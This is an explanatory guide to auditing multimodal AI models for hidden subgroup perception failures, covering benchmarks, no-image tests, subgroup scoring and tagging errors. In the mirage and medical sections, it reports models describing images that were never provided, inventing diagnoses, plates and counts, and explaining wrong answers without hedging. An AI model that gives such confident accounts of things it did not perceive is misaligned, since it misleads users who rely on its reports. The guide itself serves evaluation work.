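# Detecting hidden subgroup perception failures in multimodal AI models

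## What a hidden subgroup failure is

A program for reading chest X-rays was much better at finding collapsed lungs when the image also showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports scores of 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without one, and 0.87 for all patients together, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

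A hidden subgroup failure occurs when an AI model makes far more errors on one describable type of input than on the rest, but neither the overall score nor the model's output indicates this. The X-ray program only scored images for a fixed list of diseases. A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, such as images, audio or video together with text, and people ask it almost any question, so nobody can list in advance all the subgroups on which it might fail. Most of the research concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text.

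### How a vision-language model reads an image

A VLM usually consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Some detail can disappear before any of them runs, because software shrinks images that exceed a size limit. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to image input for its Claude models, a screenshot of 3840×2160 pixels becomes 2576×1449 for Claude 4.7 and later models and 1456×819 for the others. A letter 20 pixels tall in the original is less than 8 pixels tall in the smaller version. Ordinary documents shrink too. In Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, an A4 page scanned at 1075×1520 pixels becomes 924×1307 for models with the lower limit, losing about a quarter of its pixels. Senders get no warning unless they request an error instead of a resize.

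Next, the model splits the image into a grid of small squares called patches. The encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Patches with similar content get similar numbers. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand on images paired with captions.

The connector converts these embeddings into the form in which the language model takes in words, and some connectors also compress them. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares three open models that each start from 576 patch embeddings. LLaVA passes on all 576, Qwen2.5-VL merges neighbours four at a time and passes on 144, and Idefics2 passes on 64. To see what was lost, the researchers trained a second network to rebuild the original embeddings from the connector's output, and marked the patches it rebuilt worst. Asked "What is the fifth number?" about one photograph,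 LLaVA answered 18. The correct answer was 8, and the patches showing it were among the ten worst in the image. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a patch may be rebuilt badly because the connector destroyed the detail or because the second network never learned to recover it. Fewer embeddings can also work better than the full set. When the researchers used the embeddings to look up pictures of the same bird species, Qwen2.5-VL put a correct match in the top five for 12% of pictures before the connector and 26% after it.

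The language model receives the image embeddings and the words of the question as one sequence, and writes its answer a piece at a time. Visual detail can reach the language model and still not affect the answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect evidence of an object's color, material or shape inside two models. They estimate that evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of the wrong answers from LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Both models are small, and the proportions may be quite different for errors in counting or reading fine print.

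Some recent models, such as Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL, have no separate encoder. They feed image patches almost directly to the language model, which has to learn in its own training what an encoder would have supplied. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models of both designs and found that a pretrained encoder mainly contributes layout, the information in how patches are arranged next to one another, and with it the ability to read text. For digits in answers about documents, adding the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it. The public encoder-free models had closed most of the gap in layout information, so the design alone does not determine which details a model will miss.

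### Perception errors and other errors

A perception error is a wrong answer caused by the model misreading the input. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. This is a perception error whether the encoder failed to pass on the color or the language model received that information and didn't use it.

A model can also see an image correctly but lack a fact it needs to answer a question. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was shown a Pale Tussock Moth and asked where the insect was native to. The model answered the East Coast of North America, although the moth comes from Asia and Europe. But when asked whether the insect was a Pale Tussock Moth, it said yes. Faulty reasoning is a different kind of failure. For example, a model might correctly read from a chart that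 sales were 40 in one year and 55 in the next, but conclude that sales fell.

A wrong answer alone often doesn't show why the model failed. In another example from Vo and colleagues, a model places a palace complex in Beijing because it has mistaken the Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City. From the answer alone, this looks like a geography error. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts misidentified objects as visual perception errors, along with misjudged spatial relations and misread symbols and diagrams, so the palace mistake fits its definition. The case is still borderline, because the model may have perceived the buildings accurately but never learned what the Mukden Palace looks like.

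An auditor who counts every wrong answer about an image as a perception failure will overstate how often perception fails, perhaps several times over. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 27 models they tested, by cause. Reasoning accounted for 41.5% of the errors, visual perception for 22.8% and gaps in knowledge for 17.9%; the rest were misunderstandings and calculation mistakes. They had already removed the easy questions, so these proportions apply to hard ones. The causes also respond to different remedies. When five models reasoned at high effort instead of low, their average score rose from 38.9 to 49.1 on science and mathematics, but only from 59.2 to 60.7 on visual perception.

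### Subgroups and the arithmetic of averages

A subgroup, or slice, is a set of inputs that share a describable property. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives photographs of vintage cars as an example, and says a model underperforms on a slice when its results are significantly worse on it than overall. The shared property must be something other than the model getting the inputs wrong. Every imperfect model has a 100% error rate on the inputs it gets wrong, and that set is useful only if its members have something else in common.

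Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and publish an aggregate score, one number averaged over all the items. If the subgroups do not overlap and together cover the whole benchmark, the overall accuracy is the sum of each subgroup's share of the items times the accuracy on that subgroup:

overall accuracy = (share₁ × accuracy₁) + (share₂ × accuracy₂) + …

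A model can score 95% on a benchmark while being right on only 40% of photographs of more than twenty objects, if those photographs make up 3% of the items. They contribute 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012 to the overall accuracy. The other 97% of the items contribute the remaining 0.938, so the model's accuracy on them is 0.938 / 0.97, or 96.7%.

If the model did as well on crowded photographs as on everything else, its overall score would rise from 95% to 96.7%, a gain of 1.7 points. Even perfect accuracy on the crowded photographs would add only 1.8. The loss from a weak subgroup is its share of the questions times the gap between its accuracy and that of the rest, here 0.03 × 56.7 points, so even a large gap barely lowers the overall score when the share is small. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of sampling error of about 1.4 points either way, which is nearly as large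 as the whole effect of the failure.

The list of errors is more informative than the score. Of those 1,000 questions, 30 involve crowded photographs, and the model gets 18 of them wrong. It gets 32 of the other 970 wrong. The crowded-photograph subgroup therefore makes up 3% of the questions and produces 36% of the mistakes. Anyone who read the 50 wrong answers would probably notice how many involve crowded photographs.

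### Why nobody notices

Reading the errors helps only if the reader recognises what they have in common, and often no label identifies it. A benchmark may record each image's subject and source but not how many objects it contains. Stanford AI Lab points out that many chest X-ray collections do not record which images show a drain, so nobody can compute separate scores for images with and without one. Existing labels may also fail to match the groups where a model does badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model for detecting enlarged hearts had accuracies from 0.80 to 0.94 across labelled groups, but from 0.61 to 0.92 across groups picked out by an algorithm.

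Even where subgroup labels exist, the average hides the failure if nobody uses them. Two models can both score 95% overall when one is right 95% of the time on every kind of image and the other is right only 40% of the time on crowded photographs. A ranking by overall score puts them level. The subgroup doesn't have to be tiny. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 55.2% across the seven abilities that Yuan and colleagues tested, but it scored 77.2% on spatial understanding and 31.5% on visual logic.

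A user might still catch the error if the answer looked doubtful, but a VLM writes as fluently about an image it has misread as about one it has read correctly. Its description of a blurred photograph, for example, may give no sign of the blur. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five models, two of which found none of 432 collapsed lungs yet explained their negative answers in specific anatomical terms and without hedging.

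### When the deployment differs from the benchmark

A failure that lowers a benchmark score by 1.7 points can lower accuracy far more in use, because the benchmark's creators chose its mix of subgroups, and a particular product's users will have a different mix. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a diagnostic model that does badly on younger patients and is deployed in a children's hospital. A comparable setting for the model above would be a warehouse that counts stock from photographs of its shelves. Anthropic warns that Claude's counts may be imprecise, especially for large numbers of small objects.

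If crowded photographs make up 30% of what the warehouse sends and accuracy on each kind of image stays the same, overall accuracy is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.967, or 79.7%.

| Per 1,000 images | Benchmark | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded photographs | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong answers on crowded photographs | 18 | 180 |
| Wrong answers on all other images | 32 | 23 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 79.7% |

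The model is the same in both columns, but its error rate has risen from 5% to 20%, and nearly nine in ten errors now come from crowded photographs. A buyer who knew the accuracy for each subgroup could have predicted this by estimating what share of the warehouse's photographs are crowded. The overall accuracy of 95% would not have been enough, because a model with no weakness on crowded photographs could have the same overall accuracy.

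The calculation assumes that accuracy within each subgroup is the same in the warehouse as on the benchmark. That may be optimistic, as the warehouse's crowded photographs could also be darker or show more objects than the benchmark's. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, since a miscount of pallets and a missed collapsed lung lower an accuracy score by the same amount. A subgroup can therefore be worth auditing because its errors would do serious harm, even if it will remain rare.

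### The order of an audit

An audit starts by asking the model the questions without the images, because questions it can answer that way do not measure perception. The auditor then scores a chosen set of subgroups separately, searches for unlabelled ones, and generates new questions to test the suspected subgroups. The auditor confirms any failure on fresh inputs before asking whether misperception, missing knowledge or poor reasoning caused it. The last step is to check how reliable the model's own statements and confidence are on that subgroup, since a user in the warehouse may have nothing else to rely on.

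## Testing whether the answers come from the image

If an auditor doesn't first run the questions without their images, a comparison between subgroups may only show which subgroup's answers are easier to guess from the wording of the questions.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to 2017, when researchers found that models trained on an early set of questions about photographs could often answer from the text alone. Current models are much better at this and sometimes need only a few words. One question in the benchmark *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) asks what physical process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing. Without the picture, GPT-6 Astra answered that it was a flash flood or debris flow, and cited uprooted trees and exposed roots as evidence.

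### The no-image test

1. Run the model on every question with its image and record the accuracy for each subgroup.
2. Remove the images and run the same questions again, keeping the prompt, the settings and the scoring method unchanged. Do not tell the model that an image is missing.
3. Repeat the second run several times, because a single correct answer may be luck.
4. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
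5. For each subgroup, subtract the second accuracy from the first.

The result is the image gain:

image gain = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image

Repeating the no-image test matters most when questions have few possible answers. GPT-6 Astra attempted all 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* three times without images. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts, which is roughly what guessing would produce on questions with two likely answers. Refusals have the opposite effect and make the gain from the image look too large, because a model that declines to answer without the image scores zero even if the question's wording reveals the answer.

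Suppose an auditor tests two subgroups of 200 questions, each with four answer options.

| | Shelf photographs | Road-sign photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the image | 70% (140 right) | 70% (140 right) |
| Accuracy without the image | 25% (50 right) | 60% (120 right) |
| Image gain | 45 points | 10 points |

Without the image, the model does no better than random guessing on the shelf photographs, so the wording of the questions reveals almost nothing about the answers. On the road signs, it gets 120 questions right without the image. If it still gets those right with the image, it answers only 20 of the other 80 correctly, which is 25%, the same as guessing. The model may hardly be reading the road signs, even though it scores 70% on both sets.

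A small gain can also occur because the model already answers many of the questions correctly without the image. The road-sign questions allowed a gain of at most 40 points, and an auditor who wants to know how well the model reads road signs needs questions that require looking at the signs. A model that scores 30% with the image and 25% without it is more worrying, because the questions did require the image and it barely helped. With 200 questions per subgroup, each gain has a margin of error of about 9 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so a gain of 10 points is barely distinguishable from zero. Comparing the two runs question by question usually narrows the margin.

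Some studies report a ratio instead, dividing accuracy without the image by accuracy with it. This gives credit for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for it by subtracting *c*, the accuracy expected from guessing, from both numbers:

corrected ratio = (accuracy without image − *c*) / (accuracy with image − *c*)

In the example above, the corrected ratio is 0 for the shelves and 0.78 for the road signs. The correction can change the conclusion about a benchmark. A small model had similar uncorrected ratios on BLINK (0.83) and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse (0.85), but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. Asking for free-form answers removes most lucky guesses but not the clues in the text. On one set of ordinary free-form questions, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy without the images.

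Models can answer far fewer questions without the image in other question sets. Singla and colleagues drew 540 images and their questions from 21 public benchmarks and tested six small open models. The models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. The share of questions a model can answer without the image therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, so an auditor has to measure it separately for each test set.

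### The Stanford mirage study

In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on leading commercial models and also examined what the models write when an image is missing. The researchers call an answer a mirage if it describes an image the model never received and shows no sign of doubt.

Phantom-0 measures how often models answer as if they had seen an image when none was provided. It contains 200 open-ended questions about images that don't exist, ten in each of 20 categories, and every question was sent as plain text. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and a response that did neither counted as a mirage. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told them to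 rely on the visual evidence, most reached 90% to 100%. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

A mirage rate shows how a model behaves when an image is missing, but not whether it uses the images it does receive. To test that, the researchers ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average. On individual benchmarks they kept 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

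These ratios are not corrected for guessing, so some of the accuracy the models kept without images is due to luck. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, has only yes/no questions, so a model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep more than 60% of its score. For three models and three benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of correct answers without images, which is enough to calculate the image gain. Each cell shows this gain, which is accuracy with images minus accuracy without them, in percentage points.

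| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76 − 48 = 28 | 68 − 50 = 18 | 81 − 45 = 36 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 66 − 44 = 22 | 66 − 49 = 17 | 78 − 38 = 40 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 62 − 44 = 18 | 64 − 45 = 19 | 69 − 32 = 37 |

On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro is only 5 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro by ordinary accuracy, but its image gain is about twice as large. Some of that difference may come from refusals, which the counts don't separate from wrong answers. The counts also contradict the study's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the improvement from adding them, because Gemini 3 Pro's improvement was larger on both MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. Still, 45% to 50% accuracy on MMMU-Pro without images is high for four-option questions, especially since the benchmark's developers had filtered out questions that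 text-only models could solve.

The most extreme result came from radiology. The researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of its kind, with every image removed. On held-out questions, the model outscored all the commercial models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options. In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without providing any image. It reported diseases far more often than normal findings, and its most common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

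The study also shows why the prompt should not mention the missing image. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was gone and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in 5. The researchers suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if an image were present, and becomes more conservative when asked to guess. They did not test this explanation directly. Either way, a test that asks for guesses can miss questions that the model could answer without the image.

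As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark. That share overstates how many questions were flawed, because if three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right 49% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, which is below chance, probably because B-Clean keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. For an audit, it is safer to keep all the questions and report the image gain, or to delete only those that the model answers correctly in repeated runs without the images.

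Later studies found that newer models still answer without evidence, though at very different rates. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, questions with the right image, an unrelated image or a black one. They report mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%, but these are percentages of all questions, including those with the right image. The models answered 76% to 100% of the questions with an unrelated or black image.

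*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) reused the Stanford medical-diagnosis prompt, which falsely states that an image is attached. Each request gave the supposed patient's age, sex and race. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type, Claude Opus 4.7 for 6 of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only rarely. Small changes in wording had large effects. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 requests about a "skin mole" for a 65-year-old white man, but refused every request that used "skin lesion" instead. A low rate of invented diagnoses with a single phrasing is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice a missing image.

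### Hiding part of the image

Removing the whole image shows whether a model needs the picture, but not which part of the picture it uses. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on several benchmarks, mainly POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The models scored 94% to 98% with the images and 50% to 57%, close to chance, without them. With three quarters of each image blacked out, they still scored 76% to 81%, which casts doubt on POPE as a test of perception even though it passes the no-image test.

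The researchers then took questions whose correct answer was yes and blacked out only the pixels of the object each question asked about, which they located automatically. The models had answered yes to 93–99% of these questions, and still answered yes to 67–94% after the change. The black patch keeps the object's outline, which may be enough to identify it. Covering the whole rectangle around the object lowered the range to 44–84%. Finally, the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, which made the correct answer no. Six models still answered yes 27–63% of the time.

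The rest of the scene probably explains many of these answers. A photograph of a baseball game suggests a glove whether or not one is visible. The object still had some effect, since the probability the models gave to "yes" fell relative to "no" even in many cases where the answer stayed the same. A large image gain shows that the images helped, but that help may have come from the setting. For a subgroup defined by a particular object or detail, an auditor should also hide or replace that detail and check whether the answer changes.

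### Answers from memory

A model can also recognise what an image shows and then answer from memory. When asked how many stripes are on a shoe, it may recognise the Adidas logo and answer three without counting. The no-image test won't detect this because the model needs the photograph to identify the brand, so the image gain is large. Researchers detect it by altering the picture so that the remembered answer is wrong.

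*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on altered images, such as Adidas logos with a fourth stripe and animals with an extra leg. It made similar changes to flags, chess sets and game boards, and also used optical illusions and grids with one irregular cell. All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05%. That average includes yes/no questions about illusions, where guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 9% across the five categories of familiar objects, and 2% for animals alone.

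The models gave the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or, for the grids, from the surrounding pattern in 75.70% of all answers. Poor counting should produce a scatter of wrong numbers. The background helps a model recognise the subject, and removing it raised average accuracy to 38%. Some of the images are also hard for people, whose scores under time limits ranged from about 45% to 96%.

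*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 27 classic optical illusions and altered versions of them. In one classic illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the altered versions, the two circles really are unequal. The researchers asked each model both whether the two circles were the same and whether they were different, and counted an image as correct only if both answers were right.

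| | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 48.09% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 48.09% |

The two models have identical averages, but GPT-5 fails almost completely on one subgroup. Answering from memory explains only part of this failure. On control images without the pattern that causes the illusion, GPT-5 still fell from 96.55% to 52.24% when the shapes changed. About half of its drop therefore has some other cause, such as difficulty seeing small differences. Qwen2.5-VL-3B dropped much more on the control images than on the illusions, which suggests its vision is weak in general.

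When the researchers told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy on altered size illusions rose by 64 points, but its accuracy on the originals fell by 84. They take the rise as evidence that the model can see the difference once it stops relying on memory. However, a model that switched from usually answering "same" to usually answering "different" would show the same pattern, so this result alone doesn't establish that GPT-5 can see the difference.

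Newer models have the same weakness with missing parts. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) erased an expected part, such as an airplane's engines, from each of 118 images and asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models reported the part as visible in 93% to 98% of the unedited images, but reported it as missing in only 44% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the edited ones.

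A model that always answered "visible" would score 100% on the unedited images, so the high scores on them are weak evidence on their own. The two lowest-scoring models failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "hard to see" for 40% of the missing parts and "clearly visible" for 16%, while Qwen 3.5 Flash chose "clearly visible" for 52%. Most scores stayed below 75% even when Guo and colleagues gave the models a simulated detector's report that it had not found the part. Tools for cropping and adjusting the image changed the scores of the three models tested by less than 5 points. With only 118 images, each score has a margin of error of up to 9 points, so small differences between models mean little.

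Familiar objects with something altered are therefore a separate subgroup. Ordinary benchmarks contain very few of them because photographs mostly show dogs with four legs and airplanes with engines, so all three teams had to make their own images. Like the crowded photographs in the earlier example, altered objects are too rare on a benchmark to lower the overall score much, but a factory that photographs products to find missing or extra parts would encounter the failure every day. To test for it, an auditor can pair each normal image with an altered version, score the two sets separately, and record how often the wrong answers on altered images would be correct for the normal ones.

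### Limits of the no-image test

A correct answer without the image may reflect legitimate knowledge. Some medical questions describe the patient's history, which a good doctor would use too. Such questions can still measure how well a model diagnoses, but they are a poor measure of how well it reads the scan. A correct answer without the image also doesn't prove that the model ignores the image when it has one, since it may use the image and reach the same answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison of answers with and without the image as only a proxy for whether the model used the image, because the output alone cannot show this.

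Models may also react to how unusual a missing or blank image is. Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to the POPE questions. Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it when there was no image and chose it 5% of the time when three quarters of the image was black, but 81% of the time when the researchers mixed heavy noise into the image.

Testing only with blank images may miss failures that occur with other images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that stopped a model from answering questions about blank images. The trained model still answered some questions when the image was of the right kind but not the one the question was about, and it sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images.

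The auditor can address this by adding a third run that shuffles the images within each subgroup, so that every question is paired with a real picture from the same subgroup but not its own. The model then receives a normal input, although some of the swapped pictures will still support the correct answer, especially on yes/no questions. If accuracy is similar with images removed, blanked and shuffled, the choice of method probably matters little. If it differs, the auditor should report the image gain for each method.

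## Choosing subgroups and scoring each one

Once the no-image test has shown which questions depend on their images, the auditor can divide the test set into subgroups and score each one. Subgroups can be based on the visual ability a question needs, the condition of the image, its content, or the people who appear or speak in it. It is best to choose these attributes before looking at the errors, because searching enough attributes will always turn up a low-scoring group. A question can count towards several scores. For example, one about a blurred photograph of a Tamil shop sign counts towards the scores for text reading, blurred images and Tamil script.

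### Where the labels come from

Metadata is the easiest source of subgroup labels to use. An image file includes its width and height, software can estimate blur, and the speech collection Common Voice includes speakers' self-reported accents and ages. Metadata rarely includes which visual ability a question needs, so people usually have to label that. Human labelers don't always agree, and Elobaid (2026) notes in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* that even trained dermatologists agree only moderately about skin type.

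The auditor can also have another model tag the inputs, but tagging mistakes will then affect the audit's results. In the earlier example, accuracy was 40% on crowded photographs and 96.7% on the rest. If a quarter of the photographs tagged as crowded are not crowded, the measured accuracy for that group is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.967, or 54%, which makes the failure look much milder. The distortion is worse if the tagger shares the tested model's weakness. For example, a tagger that undercounts objects will fail to tag as crowded many of the photographs that the tested model also undercounts.

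Some models are useless as taggers. When Elobaid asked Qwen2.5-Omni to sort faces into six skin types, it put 99.8% of them into type 3. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports a similar collapse for accents. Three speech models named the right accent in 19.4% of 180 recordings, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six accents. They answered "Mainstream US English" for 171 of the recordings. Before relying on a tagger, an auditor should check a sample of its tags by hand, including inputs that the tagger left out of the subgroup.

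### The visual ability a question needs

The most detailed recent breakdown by ability comes from Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, a benchmark published in November 2026. It has 2,876 short-answer questions in 21 ability groups, including counting, line tracing and chart reading. Every question had to pass five gates:

1. **Question clarity.** Annotators rewrite the question until its wording settles matters such as whether partly hidden objects count.
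2. **Answer uniqueness.** There is exactly one verified answer.
3. **Visual grounding.** The image alone supports that answer, without specialist knowledge.
4. **Human solvability.** Three adults working independently all give the verified answer. They have 60 seconds and may zoom in.
5. **Text-only shortcut filtering.** The researchers check the question without its image, and rewrite or remove it if the answer can be inferred.

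Eight models attempted each question three times. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, at 65.6%, and highest on counting, at only 27.5%. Qwen-3.8-Max was less than two points behind it overall, but GPT-6 Astra led by 92.6% to 63.0% on recognising grids, and Qwen-3.8-Max led by 66.9% to 53.9% on recognising written characters.

In an earlier round of testing, before the researchers updated the results for GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed 461 questions (16.0%) on all three attempts, including 61.8% of the counting questions. One counting question asks how many rings have the same color as a marked ring. The answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. It is hard to see how three people each counted 106 rings in a minute, especially as the rules call for removing questions that need extensive manual counting. Some of the counting questions may therefore be harder for people than the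 benchmark's design implies.

After applying the five gates, Su and colleagues removed questions from the benchmark that models already answered too easily, so the scores do not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. This screening may also distort comparisons between abilities. If it removed nine in ten line-tracing questions but only one in ten counting questions, the line-tracing score would cover only the hardest tenth of the original questions, while the counting score would cover nearly the full range of difficulty. The researchers do not report how many questions they removed, which models they used for screening, or what threshold they set.

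The other limitation is the scoring rule, pass@3, which counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is right. Under this rule, a model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve 66% of questions. GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy per attempt could be from 21.9%, if it was right only once on each solved question, to 65.6%, if it was right all three times. For counting, the range is 9.2% to 27.5%. A user who asks once gets the average accuracy, so an audit should report that too.

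*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) did report the average over three runs. Its 388 questions, in 22 subtypes, are based on visual tasks for young children. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest among the models with 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for 16 adults. The difference between 49.7% and the later 65.6% does not measure progress, because the questions and the scoring rule both changed.

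Subtype scores can still distinguish weaknesses shared by every model tested from those of particular models. No model scored above 20.5% on counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, although the adults got all of these right. In one line-following subtype, eight of the 12 models scored zero, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%. The subtypes average fewer than 18 questions each, so only large differences like these deserve much attention.

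### Image conditions

Resolution, blur and the number of objects are easier to study than abilities, because an auditor can often vary them while keeping everything else the same. For example, showing a model the same photograph at five sizes separates the effect of size from the effect of subject.

The boundaries between groups matter. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) divided generated images into five groups by number of objects. Most models made only small errors below ten objects, but the errors grew sharply beyond 30. A single "more than twenty" group would mix images from before and after that increase. Striped or checkerboard backgrounds increased errors too. Crowding also involves the variety of objects. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025), accuracy fell as the images went from one kind of object to two and then three. Test images for a warehouse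 with mixed stock would need to vary both the number of objects and the number of kinds.

Accuracy can change less predictably with resolution. *Res-Bench* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on images at a series of sizes. Accuracy rose at every step for MiniCPM-o 2.6, but on some tasks accuracy was only weakly linked to resolution and changed sharply between neighbouring sizes. These models are old, and newer ones may be steadier. Still, comparing only one low and one high resolution could miss a size at which a model does badly.

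### Content: scripts, regions and rare combinations

Some of the largest recorded gaps are between writing systems. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested transcription in 158 scripts and counted a sentence as correct if no more than 5% of its characters were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best model overall, scored 95.3% on Latin script, 82.7% on nine other widely used scripts and 7.7% on the remaining 148, which include Khmer, Sinhala and Ethiopic. When a model couldn't read a script, its output usually gave no sign of this. For example, a model shown Gujarati might write fluent text in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi.

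The average depends heavily on how these groups are weighted. Kargaran and colleagues average the three tiers, which gives Gemini 61.9%. Weighting every script equally would give it 12.5%.

*Polytropos* (2026) found that accuracy in naming the culture that produced a museum artefact was 80% for East Asia and 25% for the Americas, though missing knowledge may explain some of that gap. The wording of the prompt can also affect gaps between regions. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) found that the gap in recognition between household objects from richer and poorer homes was smaller when the prompt described an object's function ("cleans dishes and utensils") than when it named the object ("dishwasher"). An auditor who finds a gap between regions should try a second wording before attributing the gap to the images.

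A model may also recognise two things separately but fail when they appear together. Qu and Xie, in *Worse Together*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, show that the captions in a model's training data help predict which combinations will cause trouble. They studied CLIP, an image encoder on which many VLMs are built, and used a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

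Here p(a) is the share of captions that mention *a*, and p(a, b) is the share that mention both *a* and *b*. If two words each appear in one caption in 1,000, they would appear together by chance in one caption in a million. PMI is positive if they appear together more often than that and negative if less often. Two very common objects can therefore have a low PMI.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, details tests on 200,000 generated images, each showing the object CLIP had to name next to something else. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but with a gap of only 14 points, it can only describe averages over many images, and PMI is little help in predicting whether CLIP will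 fail on a particular photograph. Pasting a small picture of something unlikely to appear with the object into real photographs lowered accuracy by up to 10 points.

The effect carried over to LLaVA-1.5, a VLM that uses CLIP. The gap was 15 points on open-ended questions in two benchmarks, but only 4 points on yes/no questions, where lucky guesses narrow it. Word counts from a public dataset, LAION-400M, predicted errors almost as well for a version of LLaVA whose CLIP encoder came from OpenAI, which has not published the encoder's training data. This is the most useful result for auditors, who could use the same counts to list unlikely pairs of objects from a customer's own images and test those first, even on a closed model.

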